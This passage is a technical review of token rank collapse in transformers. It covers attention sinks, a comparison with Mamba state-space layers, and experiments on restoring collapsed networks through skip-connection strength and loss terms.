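Wu and colleagues prove that attention with a causal mask and normalisation can have stable states of every possible rank. This depends on the value matrices, since orthogonal ones still lead to collapse under mild conditions on the input. In simulations, tokens also appeared to reach a particular high-rank state only from small regions of starting values. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) proves that normalisation leaves the exact rank unchanged under certain conditions. The two results are compatible, because rescaling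 tokens cannot change their rank in a single step but can change the state they approach over many layers.

Trained models seem to fall between keeping tokens fully distinct and collapsing them completely. On 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts, Wu and colleagues found that the token matrices of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT kept full rank in every layer, while the cosine similarity between tokens rose with depth. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues that token collapse can be good or bad, since bringing token representations closer together sometimes helps a task.

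Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, found many token pairs with a cosine close to 1 in GPT-2 Medium and a vision transformer, despite their skip connections. Their remedy carries attention scores from layer to layer. With $S_n$ for the new scores in layer $n$, the softmax receives

$$H_n = \alpha' H_{n-1} + (1-\alpha')S_n .$$

The change removed the peak at 1 and lowered GPT-2 Medium's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 20.9 to 19.6. It also reweights the skip connection, so the carried scores may not explain the whole gain. Carried scores cannot replace skip connections. In vision transformers without skip connections, they raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 57% to 86% at four layers, but at twelve layers accuracy was at chance with or without carried scores.

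### Attention sinks as a brake on mixing

A trained model can also limit averaging by directing attention to a token that contributes almost nothing. If a head puts 80% of its attention on the first token, and that token's value vector is nearly zero, only 20% is left for mixing in other tokens. The skip connection then carries the hidden state forward almost unchanged.

In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue that attention sinks form because they help keep tokens distinct. They changed one word in a prompt to Gemma 7B and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states. It spread much further when they removed the special marker that normally starts the text.

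If attention sinks limit mixing between tokens, larger models and longer texts should need more of them. In the Llama 3.1 family, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads that gave the first token more than 80% of their attention on average.

| Model | Layers | Heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 78% |

They also trained models of about 120 million parameters on texts of different lengths, keeping the total number of tokens the same. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and became common with longer texts.

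Both results fit the theory, but they do not show that a model needs strong sinks. The small models trained with different ways of separating documents all had a validation loss of 2.67, although the share of heads with a sink ranged from 28% to 91%. Removing the starting marker from a model that had always seen it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. This shows that the model depends on the marker, but removing it also made the input unfamiliar.

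The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists preventing over-mixing as one of several explanations for attention sinks, alongside the softmax constraint described earlier. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets a head output nothing, which removes the reason for a sink. A model with such a gate could limit mixing without a sink.

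### Attention compared with state-space layers

State-space layers, such as those in the language model Mamba, process text in order and update a fixed-size summary, rather than averaging over all earlier tokens as transformers do. *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) compared the two designs on about 500,000 token vectors per layer. Mamba-1.4B had a higher RankMe than the transformer Pythia-1.4B in all but the final layers, and a single direction accounted for much less of its variance.

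The clearest evidence comes from Jamba2, a hybrid model with both attention and Mamba layers. Its attention layers consistently lowered RankMe and strengthened the leading direction, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. Because this happens within one model, differences in training data cannot explain it. However, the measurements pool tokens from many texts, so they reflect dimensional concentration rather than token rank collapse within a text. Massive activations on the first tokens could also explain part of the leading direction.

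Mamba's higher RankMe did not give it more usable capacity. When Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compressed both models' hidden states to the same number of dimensions, predictions worsened by similar amounts in almost every layer. Probes restricted to the same rank also did about equally well at recovering facts from the two models. There is therefore little support for replacing attention layers just to raise RankMe.

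State-space layers also need skip connections to keep tokens distinct. *Controllable AI* (2026) reproduces an experiment that varied the strength of the skip connection in ALBERT and Mamba. The tokens collapsed in both models when the strength was near zero.

### Trying to repair a collapsed network

Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested whether a loss term can reverse token rank collapse after it has happened. They trained transformers with 12 or 24 blocks and about 10 million parameters on web text. In each block, they multiplied the skip connection by a factor $\alpha$:

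$$x \leftarrow \alpha x + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{LN}(x)), \qquad x \leftarrow \alpha x + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(x)) .$$

Here LN is layer normalisation and MLP is the feed-forward layer. They kept $\alpha$ at 1 for 1,500 steps and then lowered it to 0.02 over the next 1,500. They measured the stable rank of the centred tokens in the last block, which was almost 8 in healthy networks, and counted a network as collapsed when this rank fell below 1.5.

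Ten networks collapsed in the main study. Two recovered on their own before treatment, and the other eight stayed collapsed, with a loss of about 7.6 nats. That is 1.7 to 1.9 nats higher than the loss of healthy networks, and almost the same as that of a model that predicts tokens using only how often each one occurs.

Hofmann and Mäder then continued training copies of each collapsed network for 4,000 steps. The two main loss terms use $Q = \sqrt{\text{stable rank} - 1}$, which is zero when all the variation lies along one direction:

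$$\text{penalty} = 1 - \frac{Q^2}{d-1}, \qquad \text{hinge} = \max(0,\ s_0 - Q) ,$$

where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $s_0$ is the healthy value of $Q$. The slope of $Q^2$ is $2Q$, so the penalty's gradient fades as the network approaches full collapse. The hinge has a constant slope in $Q$ and keeps pushing. A third term penalised the squared cosine between tokens. While testing these terms, Hofmann and Mäder held $\alpha$ at 0.02.

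| Treatment | Networks whose rank recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 8 |
| Penalty, at normal or fourfold strength | 0 of 8 each |
| Hinge, at normal or fourfold strength | 0 of 8 each |
| Cosine term | 0 of 8 |
| $\alpha$ raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 |
| $\alpha$ set to 0.1 at once | 2 of 8 |
| $\alpha$ set to 0.3 at once | 7 of 8 |
| $\alpha$ set to 0.6 at once | 8 of 8 |

A network counts as recovered here if its rank reached half its healthy value. In a second set of ten networks, again none recovered with a loss term, and all ten recovered when $\alpha$ returned gradually to 1.

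Weakness does not explain why the loss terms failed. The hinge's gradient was about 9% as large as that of the next-token loss, and 31% as large when the hinge was four times as strong. The corresponding figure for the normal penalty was 0.3%. Even at ten times the strength, and exempt from the usual limit on gradient size, the hinge did not restore the rank.

The gradients were missing where the network needed them. The table shows their size on the attention weights of the 12-block networks.

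| Source of the gradient | First block | Last block |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss, healthy network | About 0.07 | About 0.07 |
| Next-token loss, collapsed network | 0.00000001 | 0.008 |
| Hinge, collapsed network | 0.34 | 0.0006 |

The next-token gradient faded on its way back from the output to the first block, and almost all of it fell on the value weights. In all but one of the 18 networks, the gradient on the query and key weights stayed below $10^{-6}$ throughout, as the analysis by Noci and colleagues would predict. The hinge acts on each block separately, but it can only enlarge differences that remain in that block's input. It raised the rank in the first block to between 8 and 9, but later blocks averaged the differences away again.

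Setting $\alpha$ to 1 changed no weights, but it immediately raised the query and key gradients at least ten-million-fold, to about their healthy size in the typical block. In 14 of the 18 networks, the rank was still below the recovery threshold at that moment, so those networks could recover only through further training.

A small increase in $\alpha$ often did not reverse the collapse. The networks collapsed when $\alpha$ fell to 0.02 to 0.03, but as it gradually rose again, they recovered only at values between 0.25 and 1. After 500 more steps in the collapsed state, setting $\alpha$ to 0.3 restored the rank in only two of eight networks, compared with seven without the delay. None of the 24-block networks recovered after any delay, though Hofmann and Mäder did not test a delayed return straight to 1.

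Collapse caused by a temporary increase in the learning rate left the gradients largely intact. Hofmann and Mäder multiplied the learning rate by 16 for 200 steps in eight healthy networks with normal skip connections. The rank collapsed within ten steps, but the query and key gradients stayed far larger than in the networks with weak skip connections. All eight networks recovered their rank without intervention. With a 32-fold increase, none recovered within 4,000 steps, although their rank was rising.

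Recovering the rank did not fully restore performance. After the skip connection was restored, loss remained 0.21 to 0.56 nats higher than in healthy networks. After the learning-rate burst, the gap was 0.86 to 1.04 nats. Some of the first gap may reflect training time lost during the collapse.

### Changing the architecture or the loss

The comparison gives an advantage to restoring the skip connection, because that removes the cause of the collapse, while the loss terms had to work against it. The networks were also small, and few real models would have such weak skip connections. With skip connections of normal strength, neither strong weight decay nor large initial weights produced a collapse. The experiment therefore does not rule out loss terms in general, but it shows that a large gradient at the loss can have almost no effect on the weights that need to change.

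In a deep transformer, it makes sense to keep the skip connections at full strength and consider $1/\sqrt{L}$ scaling before adding a loss term. A term such as the dispersion loss suits a network that is still learning, where gradients reach all the layers.

During training, the average cosine similarity between tokens of the same text is a simple warning sign of token rank collapse. *KiteNorm* (2026) finds that other measures of this collapse behave similarly in practice. The baseline is the average similarity between tokens from different texts, as in Ethayarajh's comparison for GPT-2.

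If the tokens have become nearly parallel and the loss has stopped falling, the next step is to measure the query and key gradients in each block with a single backward pass and compare them with those of a healthy checkpoint. If the gradients are many orders of magnitude too small, the architecture needs correcting, or training should restart from a checkpoint before the collapse. If they are still substantial, the network may recover once the learning rate is back to normal, but restarting can still be better. In the learning-rate experiment, restarting would have lost only 200 steps of training and avoided a gap in loss that remained 4,000 steps later.
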